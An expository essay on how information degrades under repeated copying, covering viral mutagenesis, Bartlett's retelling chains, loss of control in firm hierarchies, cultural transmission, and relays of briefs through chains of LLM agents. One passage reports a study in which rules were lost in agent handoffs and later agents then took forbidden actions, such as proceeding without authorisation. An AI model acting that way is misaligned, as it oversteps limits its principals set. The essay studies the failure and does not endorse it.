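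The two explanations also differ on what the last survivors' genomes should look like. A population beyond Eigen's threshold should spread to ever more distant sequences. In the theory of Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke, a large population accumulates mutations in the same way whether its numbers are stable or falling, so its genomes carry no sign of approaching extinction. *Topology of evolving, mutagenized viral populations* examined foot-and-mouth disease virus under mutagens and found no unusually large genetic distances in populations close to extinction. It also found that selection was still removing harmful mutations. Both findings favour extinction through too few viable offspring.

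*Favipiravir elicits antiviral mutagenesis during virus replication in vivo* reports that the drug favipiravir eliminated a mouse norovirus after five transfers between cell cultures. The researchers transferred the samples three more times without the drug, and no virus came back. The share of viral genomes able to infect had fallen during treatment. The researchers took this as a signature of error catastrophe, but one would expect the same fall if mutations were simply making more genomes useless.

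Neither theory fully explains what happens in these cultures. *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* notes that the number of mutations predicts extinction only imperfectly, and that heavily mutated genomes can interfere with the copying of healthier ones. Chance also matters, and *Two sides of the same coin* contrasts models of lethal mutagenesis, which ignore population size, with models of mutational meltdown, in which random losses help drive a population extinct.

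### A virus that improved under mutation

In 2010, Springman and colleagues tested the extinction theory with T7, a DNA virus that infects bacteria. They grew large populations for 200 generations in bacteria treated with a strong mutagen. They measured 4.3 mutations per generation in each surviving genome and assumed that 60 percent of these, about 2.6, were harmful. The theory then predicted that growth would fall from 18.3 to 8.6 doublings per hour, but after 200 generations it was 21.9. The gap between prediction and result amounts to a 20-fold difference in offspring per generation.

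Bull, Joyce and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical Complexities in the Genetic Foundations of Lethal Mutagenesis*, looked for a mistake in the test. Their estimate of initial growth, and therefore their prediction, might have been too low. The mutagen also makes the bacteria sick, so the researchers had to measure initial growth in treated bacteria, where harmful mutations were already accumulating. But a second method, which used only the first generation, gave a similar estimate. T7 might also have evolved a more accurate copying enzyme, but when the researchers prevented the enzyme from evolving, growth still did not decline as predicted.

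Bull and colleagues concluded that the theory had probably failed because it leaves out beneficial mutations. At generation 80, the virus's growth rate was about one doubling per hour below its starting value, and it then rose by about four doublings per hour. The mutagen had supplied useful changes along with the harmful ones, and the virus population was large enough and the experiment long enough for the useful ones to spread by selection. Bull and colleagues warned that a mutagenic treatment that fails to kill a virus might help it adapt.

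Another experiment with T7 may have produced a real error catastrophe. In *Experimental evolution of UV resistance in a phage*, Tom, Molineux and colleagues (2018) exposed the virus 30 times to ultraviolet light strong enough to kill 99.99 percent of the original virus. By the end, survival had improved nearly 50-fold. The virus had lost 2,100 of its 40,000 base pairs, and this deletion alone doubled its survival. A shorter genome is a smaller target, and if damage strikes at random, a genome 5 percent shorter should survive this dose about 1.6 times as often. Tom and colleagues suggest that the deletion may represent an error catastrophe, in which a version less exposed to mutation displaces a better one. If it does, the shortened virus should grow more slowly than the original without ultraviolet light.

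### Mutagenic drugs in patients

A drug's success in patients is weak evidence about error thresholds. Ribavirin acts on viruses in several ways, as *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* explains, so a patient may recover for reasons unrelated to mutations. The Covid-19 drug molnupiravir is a clearer case because its main effect is to cause mutations. In its main trial, among unvaccinated people at high risk, 6.8 percent of those who took it went to hospital or died, compared with 9.7 percent on placebo. In the British PANORAMIC trial of about 25,000 mostly vaccinated people, the figure was around 1 percent with or without the drug, although those who took it recovered several days sooner.

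Some viruses survived the treatment. In 2023, Theo Sanderson and colleagues reported coronavirus genomes with many mutations of the type that molnupiravir causes. These genomes became common in 2022, after the drug's introduction, mostly in countries and age groups that used it. Some formed small clusters, so mutated viruses had passed from one person to another. A few days of extra errors can evidently reduce the amount of virus without eliminating it.

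In the drug experiments, researchers directly observed mutations, falling infectivity and, in some cultures, extinction. They inferred error catastrophe from those results, and the inference was often doubtful. The hammerhead experiment is the closest to a direct observation of Eigen's threshold, since a population under selection lost its message with one copier and kept it with a more accurate one. To locate the threshold, researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several error rates and lengths and measure superiority independently. Without such measurements, the maximum of 7,000 to 8,000 nucleotides for early life remains a calculation.

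## Copying by people and organisations

An enzyme copies RNA one nucleotide at a time, whereas a person retelling a story takes in its meaning and later produces a new version from memory. In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied what happens when many people do this in turn. His method, serial reproduction, was a written form of the party game Chinese whispers. According to Wagoner's *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, one participant read a text and wrote it down from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. The next participant read only that version and did the same. Each series was a single line of copies, with no selection for better versions.

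Bartlett's best-known text was *War of the Ghosts*, a Native American story about a young man who joins a war party of ghosts. He is shot without feeling it, and at the next sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. In the third retelling of one chain, a great black thing flew out of his mouth. In the fourth it was his soul, and sunrise had become sunset. By the sixth the mouth was no longer mentioned and his spirit fled, and in the ninth he just died. No participant changed the story very much, but each version was slightly easier for an English reader to understand than the one before.

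Bartlett found that proper names and titles tended to disappear and that numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. Concrete events lasted better. Stories gained explanations and often a moral. Arguments lost the links between their steps and shrank to a conventional opinion. The errors were far from independent, because one omission could cause a string of later changes as people adjusted the rest of the story to make sense without the missing part.

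Drawings changed similarly. One chain began with an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl. The third participant reversed and doubled the curve of the wing, which made it look like a tail. Later participants moved the tail lower and added whiskers and a ribbon, and the eighteenth drawing was recognisably a cat. *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reprint of Bartlett's chapter on the method, describes the end point of such changes in a culture as a "thoroughly conventionalised form". When Bartlett instead had the same person retell *War of the Ghosts* several times, the first retelling made the most significant changes and set the pattern for the rest.

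Bartlett printed whole retellings and counted little, so his chains give no estimate of q. He also thought that writing a story alone in a laboratory encouraged people to shorten it, although they probably took more care than in daily life. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that textbooks have exaggerated his findings, partly because his own summaries exaggerated them. Bartlett also reported cases of remarkable accuracy, such as a Swazi herdsman who could recall the exact details of cattle sales. In the picture chains, people often preserved trivial details that fitted nothing else in the drawing.

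Ost and Costall point out that, under Bartlett's theory, people transform material that doesn't quite fit what they already know, but material that does fit should last. A later experiment supports this. Over five retellings, people recalled a familiar urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker better than *War of the Ghosts*. A striking oddity may also survive because it is odd. Details are probably most at risk when they differ from the usual in a way that nobody notices.

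### Orders passed down a hierarchy

The economist Oliver Williamson used Bartlett's chains to explain why firms do not grow without limit. In a large firm, orders travel down and information travels up through several levels of managers, so both are open to the same distortion. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) defines control, α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90 percent of an instruction gets through the first handoff and 95 percent of that gets through the second, so 85.5 percent reaches the worker.

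With n levels and the same α at each handoff, the share of the top manager's intentions that reaches the bottom is

α^(n−1)

If every manager supervises s people, the firm has s^(n−1) workers, and its useful output is proportional to (αs)^(n−1). Its profit is approximately

(P − r)(αs)^(n−1) − w₀ s^n / (s − β)

Here P is the price of a unit of output, r is the cost of materials for it, w₀ is a worker's wage, and people at each level earn β times as much as those just below them. Suppose α is 0.9, s is 10, β is 1.5, and P − r is twice a worker's wage. In units of that wage, the results are:

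| Levels | Workers | Share of intentions carried out | Output less materials | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 73% | 1,458 | 1,176 | 282 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 66% | 13,122 | 11,765 | 1,357 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59% | 118,098 | 117,647 | 451 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 53% | 1,062,882 | 1,176,471 | −113,589 |

Each new level multiplies the wage bill by ten but useful output by only nine, so profit peaks at five levels. With perfect control, profit would keep growing as levels were added. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the most profitable size to eleven levels, or ten billion workers, so other limits would stop growth before then.

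The formula includes the depth of the hierarchy but not the length of the instruction. Williamson's α is a single number for everything a superior wants, however many things that is. It behaves like the expected share of correct symbols in a line of copies, which also does not depend on the number of symbols. If an order consists of separate requirements and each survives a handoff with probability 0.9, an average of 66 percent of them reach the bottom of a five-level firm. But an order with 20 requirements has about a one in 4,600 chance of arriving complete. Williamson's model can therefore support the claim that deep hierarchies lose control, but not the claim that instructions have a maximum length.

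Some economists disputed even the limit on depth. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the limit depends on supervision and disappears if employees cannot tell when they are being checked. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, citing a mathematical refutation from 1981. The two sides are partly discussing different problems. A surprise inspection can make an employee work harder, but an inspector can correct an instruction that three managers have garbled only if the inspector knows the original.

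Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated a manager and a subordinate over time. A manager with poor information asks worse questions, gets worse answers and then gives worse orders. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control collapsed suddenly. In the other two, it stayed high until they extended the runs, when it collapsed as well. They concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. But no collapse occurred in an earlier version, in which the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions. Collapse appeared after they raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2, on the grounds that people distort unrealistic material more. Bartlett's work makes that distortion plausible but does not provide the figure of 1.2, so their conclusion seems too strong.

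### Copying the instructions

Richard Dawkins, the biologist who coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy, faced the objection that human copying is too inaccurate for natural selection to work on memes. He responded in 1999 by comparing two games. In the first, a child draws a Chinese junk, the next child copies the drawing, and so on. After 20 drawings the ship is probably unrecognisable. In the second, each child teaches the next to fold a junk out of paper. Some chains will fail when a child forgets a step, but many should end with a junk as good as the first.

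The difference is that the drawings pass on a product and the folding lessons pass on instructions. If a teacher folds a corner slightly short of the centre, the pupil understands that it was meant to reach the centre and folds it there. This removes small errors at each step, much as von Neumann's restoring stage cleaned up a blurred signal, though a pupil who learns a completely wrong fold will pass it on to every later pupil. In the drawings, small errors add up. If each drawing shifts a line by about a millimetre in a random direction, the typical error after 100 drawings is a centimetre.

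If people can copy skills this way and the better versions spread, Eigen's threshold may apply to skills. Andersson (2011), in *Paleolithic Punctuations and Equilibria*, made this argument about stone tools, which changed little for very long periods separated by short bursts of progress. Andersson suggested that early humans could not retain improvements, whereas a common explanation is that they could not invent them. Before writing existed, a learner could get crucial parts of a skill only from a living expert, and L is roughly the number of things the learner had to remember.

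His basic model is Eigen's. He then let longer skills be more useful, so that the number of learners a skill attracts is proportional to its length. The number who learn it correctly is then proportional to L × q^L, which is greatest at

L = 1 / (−ln q)

The maximum length is about 20 components at q = 0.95 and 100 at q = 0.99, or roughly one error per copying in both cases. Longer versions lose more correct learners through errors than they gain by being useful. In simulations with 10,000 sequences, skills grew to this length and stopped, although every invention in the model was an improvement. Better copying raised the maximum length, but more frequent invention did not. Each increase in q produced a burst of growth like those in the archaeological record.

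A second paper, *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems* (Andersson, 2013), simulated groups of 100 to 200 people. The average length of a skill followed the same curve but at only 36 percent of the predicted level. Skills were also prone to sudden collapse. Because learners preferred the most advanced teachers, selection could push the whole group past the ceiling at once. Fewer and fewer people then learned the skill, until by chance nobody was left to teach it. More accurate copying raised the ceiling but did not prevent these collapses. They stopped when a failed attempt to learn the full skill had a 5 percent chance of producing a simpler version that still worked. Collapses were also less frequent in larger groups.

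A skill can persist without better versions outcompeting worse ones if each learner has several possible teachers. Suppose a learner meets k people and has a probability f of picking up the skill from any one of them who has it. While the skill is rare, each generation multiplies the number of people who have it by about kf, so it survives if kf is above one. With a single teacher it always dies out eventually, as in a single line of copies. If the skill has L parts, each learned correctly with probability q, then f is q^L and the maximum length is ln k / (−ln q), or about 31 parts for five teachers at q = 0.95. This has the same form as Eigen's limit, with the number of teachers in place of superiority. The limit assumes that people who failed to learn the skill do not teach a convincing wrong version, which is reasonable for lighting a fire, where failure is obvious, but less so for a written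 brief.

These models show how a limit on culture could arise, but nobody knows where it was. Andersson acknowledges that q is very hard to measure for stone-age teaching, and calls the length of the sequences in his simulation "entirely fictive". *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) also gives accurate copying the central role, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports no clear consensus on why human culture accumulates as it does. Andersson notes that early humans could also get around the limit by finding simpler ways to describe a skill, or by leaving some of the knowledge in durable objects, which do not change when someone explains them badly.

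### Reconstruction and attractors

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thought that Dawkins's example of the paper junk proved the opposite of what Dawkins intended. He argued that a pupil who sees a crooked fold and makes a straight one is using prior knowledge to infer what the teacher meant, rather than copying what the teacher did. Sperber gave the example of a chain of people who each see the previous person's five-pointed star and draw it from memory. They will produce good stars for as long as the chain continues, because everyone already knows what a star looks like. A meaningless scribble of the same complexity would soon change beyond recognition.

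For Sperber, a tradition can be stable even if copying is poor, as long as people's changes tend in the same direction. He called the forms they tend towards attractors. Spelling is an everyday example. A cognitive anthropologist writing in Nautilus points out that most misspellings are systematic rather than random. People often misspell a word in the same way, so the error can be stable. Chains of language models also appear to have attractors.

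*More Memetic Misunderstandings* quotes Sperber's view that memetics is worthwhile only if copying and the differential success of copies overwhelmingly shape culture, with people's mental dispositions only a minor factor. The article replies that dispositions partly explain why some memes succeed. They do affect which stories people choose to retell, but that does not explain how an owl turns into a cat. A better reply is that selection needs only resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out that natural selection can work whatever the reason offspring resemble their parents. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd added in 2002 that strong attractors can even help. If retelling quickly pulls every version of a story towards one of three standard forms, those forms behave like accurately copied units, and selection can choose among them.

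Sperber's side can answer that selection then has only three forms to choose from, and that people's minds determined those forms. Both sides accept some mixture. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, discuss how much of transmission preserves information and how much constructs it. Faithful copying and attractors can also reinforce each other. *The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission and the Strength of Cultural Attractors* describes a model in which more versions gathered near an attractor when copying was fairly faithful, while very inaccurate copying could scatter them even if the attractor was strong.

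The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains of readers who each reconstruct the message they receive. Each reader starts with a prior, the probability they give to each possible message before reading anything. They use Bayes' rule to combine it with the text they receive, choose an interpretation with the resulting probability, and write a new text from it. If all readers share the same prior and every interpretation can lead to every other, the chain converges to that prior and the original message eventually has no influence. The chain stays there because, if one reader's interpretations follow the prior, their texts occur exactly as often as the next reader expects, so that reader's interpretations also follow the prior.

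Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in 2007 with chains of nine people. Each person learned to predict one quantity from another, and their answers became the examples for the next person. Some chains began with a rising straight line, others with a falling line, a curve or random points. Most ended with a rising line, the relationship people find easiest to learn. Experiments with word lists show a similar effect. As lists passed from person to person, people recalled fewer of the original words, but the rate at which they recalled related words that had never been on the list stayed about the same. These false words therefore made up a growing share of the lists.

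For example, suppose 90 percent of a firm's clients have agreed to pay within 30 days and 10 percent within 60. A chain of clerks passes on one client's terms by note, and each note has a 5 percent chance of stating the wrong terms. The table compares clerks who copy the note literally with clerks who interpret it as Griffiths and Kalish assume.

| Handoffs | Literal copying, either term correct | Interpretation, 30 days correct | Interpretation, 60 days correct |
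|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 96% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 91% | 17% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% | 11% |

After ten handoffs, interpretation gives the right term for 82 percent of all clients, compared with 67 percent for literal copying, so it would score higher on a test that averages over clients. But nearly all of its correct results are for clients with the usual terms, and the clerks could have done as well for those clients without reading the note. For a client who agreed on 60 days, interpretation is far worse than literal copying.

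Clerks who always choose the more probable term believe the note as long as the unusual term is more common than errors. If only 3 percent of clients have 60 days and 5 percent of notes are wrong, a note with 60 days on it is more likely to be wrong than right. Every clerk then writes 30 days, so the 60-day term is lost at the first handoff, while the 30-day term is passed on without error any number of times.

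## Messages relayed through language models

A language model that passes on a message behaves more like the interpreting clerk than the literal one. It reads the text, combines it with what it learned in training and writes a new version. Researchers first studied repeated relaying with versions of the telephone game. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found that chains of models pull texts towards attractors, and that the pull is stronger on a text's toxicity than on its length. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, sent texts through chains of translations. Distortion built up along the chain, but less when the prompt restricted rewriting or the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

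Later experiments counted individual facts, which makes it possible to compare them with the arithmetic of a single line of copies.

### A hundred hops

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details, such as names, dates, percentages and quotations. They relayed the article through 100 chains of AI agents, each 100 hops long. Each agent was a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash that received only the previous agent's message and an instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

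On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived all 100 hops, and most of the losses came in the first 20. If each detail had a constant error rate of about 0.011 per hop, 8.8 details would also remain after 100 hops, but about 21 would remain after 20. In the experiment, close to nine remained by then.

Some details were far more fragile than others. Hedges such as "likely to increase" and the claims people made in the article had a half-life of one hop, which means an error rate of 0.5 per hop. Percentages, quotations and durations had half-lives of one to three hops. Names of people, dates and the result of a council vote lasted longer, with half-lives between 7 and 57 hops. The budget had a half-life of more than 100 hops, which means an error rate below 0.007 per hop, and the city's name appeared in every final message.

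The messages also shrank to about 50 words, which probably explains why the losses nearly stopped. Once a message contains only its main points, an agent that has to pick out the important parts has little left to drop. A single value of q fitted to the whole chain would therefore be too high for the early hops and too low for the later ones.

The ranking of details is less certain than the overall curve, because all 100 chains began with the same article and some categories contained only one item. For instance, the perfect retention rate for place names is based on a single name, "Riverside".

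At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked one more agent to rewrite the message for a human reader. The number of details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8, as one would expect from the data processing inequality.

They also tested whether a text keeps its degree of confidence. They wrote ten versions of a short passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and sent each through 100 chains. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hops they all averaged close to 4.4, a clear example of an attractor, with less than about 0.6 between the most tentative and the most confident. A faint trace of the original order remained, but a reader of one final message could hardly have told which version it came from.

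Another text presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, less than one of the three views was still recognisable by the end of the chains. All the original texts acknowledged that every approach has drawbacks, but only 59 percent of the final ones did. The agents had often turned a disagreement between people into a framework with numbered parts.

These results are worrying for anyone who relays a specification, because a condition in a brief works much like a hedge in an article. A hedge such as "likely to increase" limits how far a reader should trust a forecast, and a condition such as "only after the client confirms" limits when an agent should act. But Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents were free to leave out whatever they considered unimportant, and a manager agent does not have to give its subagents that freedom.

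### Copying a task brief

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, the independent researcher Sicheng Zeng tested six-hop relays in which every agent had to reissue a complete brief. A program generated the briefs, which covered software migrations, incident response and logistics. Each contained twelve facts, such as who owns the task, how large the budget is, what has to happen first and what nobody may do. A separate model call read each message and answered twelve questions about it, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

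Zeng compared five formats:

- Free prose, with no further instructions.
- Careful prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word.
- JSON, a common data format, with six fixed fields such as "people" and "prohibitions".
- Triples, in which each line gives a subject, a relation and an object.
- Key-value lines, in which the agent chooses its own label for each fact.

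The strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, still had at least 97.3 percent of the facts after six hops in every format. With careful prose it had all 1,200 facts from 100 briefs, with no lasting errors, so the error rate per fact per hop was probably below one in 2,000. In a partial repeat, another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-pro, kept the exact wording of 99.5 percent of facts in careful prose.

The strong model's lowest score, an average of 97.3 percent of facts correct, came with the key-value line format. If losses were independent, that average would leave only 72 percent of the twelve-fact briefs complete. Nearly all of the loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief, and the share of correct facts stayed level after that.

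The weak model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is small enough to run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. After six hops, its messages still contained 61 to 82 percent of the facts, depending on the format. The table below uses a simpler measure, the share of facts whose exact wording was still in the message. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Format, weak model | After hop 1 | After hop 6 | Share kept per hop after the first |
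|---|---|---|---|
| Careful prose | 94.7% | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 95.9% |
| JSON with fixed fields | 84.2% | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 96.1% |

The format affects the loss in two ways. Converting ordinary prose into a rigid structure is hard for a small model, so JSON loses more than careful prose at the first hop. But JSON then loses only about 1 percent of the remaining facts per hop, while careful prose loses 3 percent. If E is the share that survives the first encoding and d the share kept at each later hop, the expected share after n hops is

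E × d^(n−1)

A high E matters most in short chains, and a high d matters most in long ones. Based on the figures in the table, JSON would overtake careful prose at about the seventh hop. Based on Zeng's question-and-answer scores, it would do so at nine or ten hops. Both estimates are extrapolations, since Zeng measured only six hops.

Structure alone does not explain why JSON lasts so well. Key-value lines are also structured and lost at least as much as JSON at the first hop, but they then drifted about three times as much on Zeng's main measure. He suggests that JSON's fixed fields help because every fact has a permanent place, so the next agent does not have to decide how to label it. This is plausible, but the experiment included only one format with fixed fields, and JSON may instead last because small models saw a lot of it in training.

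He also proposes having a strong model convert the brief into fixed fields, which weaker models then pass along. This should avoid the loss at the first encoding and keep later drift low, but he did not test it. If a strong model handles every step, careful prose is the better choice, because it was as accurate as JSON and about a quarter shorter.

### Errors that stay in the message

An accurate copier preserves mistakes as well as facts. To measure this, Zeng had the weak model relay a brief for three hops, then replaced the name of the task's owner with another plausible name. He then continued the chain for three more hops in two versions, one with the wrong name and one without it.

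The wrong name survived to the end of 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. In the untouched versions, the right name survived in 86 to 100 percent. Key-value lines lost the wrong name most often, but only because they lost more of everything.

No agent could have repaired this error, because nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was. If a brief states both a total budget and its parts, a later agent could notice that they do not add up, but Zeng did not test errors of that kind. He also injected errors only into relays that used the weak model, although a stronger model would presumably preserve a plausible wrong name at least as well.

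The wrong name did not noticeably damage the other eleven facts. In Bartlett's chains, people often changed the rest of a story to fit an earlier mistake. But little else depends on an owner's name. A wrong deadline or order of steps might do more harm, since other parts of a plan depend on them.

An agent may have sources other than the message it receives. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), later agents had their own evidence about the politicians they were judging. A bias introduced at the first agent had shrunk by more than half at the third, though it did not disappear.

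### How losses add up

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, obtained much worse results than Zeng. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. In their relays, only the first agent saw the question, and the last chose the answer.

| Agents in the chain | Handoffs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.7% |
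| 2 | 1 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 22.5% |

A reasoning model, o4-mini, fell from 89.9 percent alone to 37.0 percent in a chain of three.

Their mathematical result concerns the best that any reader could do with the messages. Let Y be the right answer, M₀ the original question and M₁ to M_n the successive messages, each written from the previous one alone. The reader gives a probability to every possible answer and pays a penalty, called log loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right one. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half costs one bit and a probability of one quarter costs two. Ao and colleagues showed that

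loss(M_n) − loss(M₀) = I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_(n−1) | M_n)

where loss(M) is the lowest average penalty that a reader of M can achieve. Each term on the right is the information about the answer that the earlier message would add for someone who has only the later one.

The proof uses the fact that the lowest average penalty is the uncertainty about Y that remains after reading the message. Someone who has M₀ learns nothing more about Y from M₁, because the first agent wrote M₁ from M₀. Uncertainty therefore rises at that handoff by exactly the amount that reading M₀ would remove for someone who has only M₁. The same holds at every later handoff, and the increases add up to the total.

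Suppose the four options are equally likely at first, and an ideal reader would be certain of the answer after reading the original question. If the first message only lets that reader narrow the answer to two equally likely options, the first handoff has lost one bit. If the second message leaves all four options equally likely, the second handoff has lost another bit. Later handoffs can't lose any more, because no information about the answer remains.

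Losses add up, but they need not be equal. Their sum cannot exceed the initial information, so the average loss per handoff must approach zero as the chain grows longer. The formula expresses the data processing inequality as a running total of losses, and it does not predict a handoff at which a message suddenly fails.

Actual accuracy can depart from the formula because real models do not make the best possible use of a message. The small rise from two agents to three is one example, though it may be chance. The five-agent score of 22.5 percent is stronger evidence, because a reader who ignored the message and guessed would get about 25 percent right. Lost information alone cannot explain a score below that, so the agents must also have misused some of what they received or added something misleading.

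Accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five agents, but nearly three-quarters of that drop came at the first handoff, between the first two agents. The summary "accuracy falls over five agents" is therefore slightly misleading. The pattern resembles the loss that Zeng found at the first encoding much more than it resembles steady drift.

### Copying and transforming

Zeng suggests that the two experiments conflict because his agents had to reproduce the content, whereas Ao and colleagues' agents had to transform it.

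The prompts support him. Ao and colleagues told the first agent to write two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering it. They did not tell it to repeat the question or the four options, so in the three-agent chain the next agent had to reason through options it might never have seen. A person given only an essay about a question would also struggle to answer it.

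However, the experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so this comparison is inconclusive. Experiments that change only the handoff are better evidence.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) repeated an earlier telephone game in which agents had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster over 15 hops, with 100 chains in each condition. However, the experiment used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured overall similarity of meaning, which can miss a single changed number. Chains without the phrase also did not differ significantly from chains whose agents had to be as inaccurate as possible, so the measure may not capture lost facts well.

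*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examined a situation closer to delegated work, in which rules forbid an agent to continue, for example because nobody has authorised the next step. When the agents passed on the task state directly, every such rule survived and no agent took a forbidden action. When the handoff compressed the rule or worked it into a plan, the rule often stopped being binding. A missing authorisation became an optional check, and an expired exception became a precedent for going ahead. With one type of rewriting, which deferred the question of ownership, 76.7 percent of the rules stopped being binding, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 60.8 percent of cases. Rules could be lost this way even when the first agent had understood them correctly.

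Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, compared different versions of the middle agent in a chain of three. The first agent reported a political claim neutrally, the second assessed the report, and the third rated the claim's truthfulness from the assessment alone. Fernandez converted the texts into points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and measured the distance between claims with different truth ratings. A balanced assessment of arguments on both sides reduced this distance by 28 percent, and a critical assessment reduced it by 17 percent. When the middle agent passed the report on unchanged, the distance stayed the same.

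The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. An assessment that looked only for reasons to believe a claim increased the distance by 45 percent because the final agent rated far more claims as true or mostly true, which does not mean that the text contained more information about the original. An earlier version of the paper reported a 41.7 percent reduction in its main fact-checking test, which fell to 10.3 percent after Fernandez corrected a mix-up between Italian and English prompts.

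Zeng's explanation therefore fits the evidence fairly well, but an instruction to copy is not enough by itself. The weak model lost 18 to 39 percent of the facts under the same instruction the strong model followed almost perfectly. Transformation is also not necessarily harmful, since the first agent in Fernandez's chain rewrote every claim as a neutral report without bringing the ratings closer together.

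Ao and colleagues provide an even better example. In another version of their relay, the first agent sent only four numbers, its probabilities for the four options. This discards the entire question, yet on a subset of 50 questions a chain of three agents then answered 75.2 percent correctly, compared with 58.1 percent when the agents wrote prose. The numbers contained what the last agent needed, and the essays often did not. (Some of the remaining gap to a single agent may have nothing to do with the relay. The single agent could think step by step, whereas this one had to produce its probabilities at once.)

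The rewritten message therefore has to keep whatever the later agents will need. This is easy to identify for a multiple-choice question, but in longer work the writer may not know what it is. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tested this with a game of eight rounds, or "lives". Either a single agent played all eight and remembered everything, or eight agents played one life each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The notes lost between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained from a full history. After eight lives, a chain of agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

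All six models learned less in the chain, and neither a stronger model nor advice on what to write removed the loss. Some rules of the game became visible only after several lives. An agent that had seen one life could not tell which details would matter later, so it left them out or passed on a guess. Agents with the same 300-character limit found the rule when they could read the record of every earlier life. The note was evidently long enough to state the rule, but the chain had lost the details needed to discover it.

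Zeng tested whether extra thinking interferes with copying. In further relays, each agent first had to explain which part of the brief was most urgent. The strong model generated 24 to 53 percent more tokens, but its accuracy changed by less than two points. This did not test transformation, because a program removed the explanations before the next agent saw the message, and the agents still had to reissue the whole brief. Neither Zeng nor Ao and colleagues ran a direct test, which would give the same briefs to the same strong model and ask for a full copy in some chains and a working summary in others.

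### Handoffs in agent systems

Outside such experiments, an orchestrator, or manager agent, usually writes a brief for a particular job, which is neither a pure copy nor a free summary. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build AI agents for a simulated business customer. An orchestrator talks to the customer and delegates the programming to a coding subagent, which sees only the orchestrator's written instructions. The researchers wanted to know how often necessary information fails to reach the subagent.

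Most lost context is hard to detect afterwards, so they looked for an exact name, "file_data". In three of the seven tasks, the finished agent receives documents in a data field with this name and cannot read them without it. The orchestrator's own instructions contain the name. In one build, the orchestrator told the coding subagent that the input might include files, but not what the field was called. The subagent guessed three other names, so the finished agent could not read any of the contracts it was supposed to review for violations of company policy.

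The researchers checked 292 builds and found that 29 had failed because the name never reached the subagent. That is 10 percent of all builds, but 23 percent of the 126 builds in which the error could occur. The count is a lower bound on lost context because it excludes business rules, test conditions and the customer's answers. In the contract-review task, builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

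Stronger models lost it less often. Each of the seven models made 18 builds that needed the field name:

| Model | Builds that lost the name, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the strongest models are largely immune, but they have too little data to be sure. A model that loses the name in 15 percent of builds would still have about a 5 percent chance of keeping it through 18 builds. Still, the result agrees with Zeng's that a model's ability makes a large difference when the task is to pass on an exact detail.

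The contract-review task accounted for 24 of the 29 losses. More than half of its builds lost the name, compared with only one of the 42 builds for the customer-calls task. This is probably because the written specification for customer calls repeats the field name, while the one for contract review does not. Even this small amount of repetition seems to have made the orchestrator much more likely to pass the name on. A single error rate per handoff would therefore describe these builds badly, because the risk depended so much on how prominent the detail was in the source.

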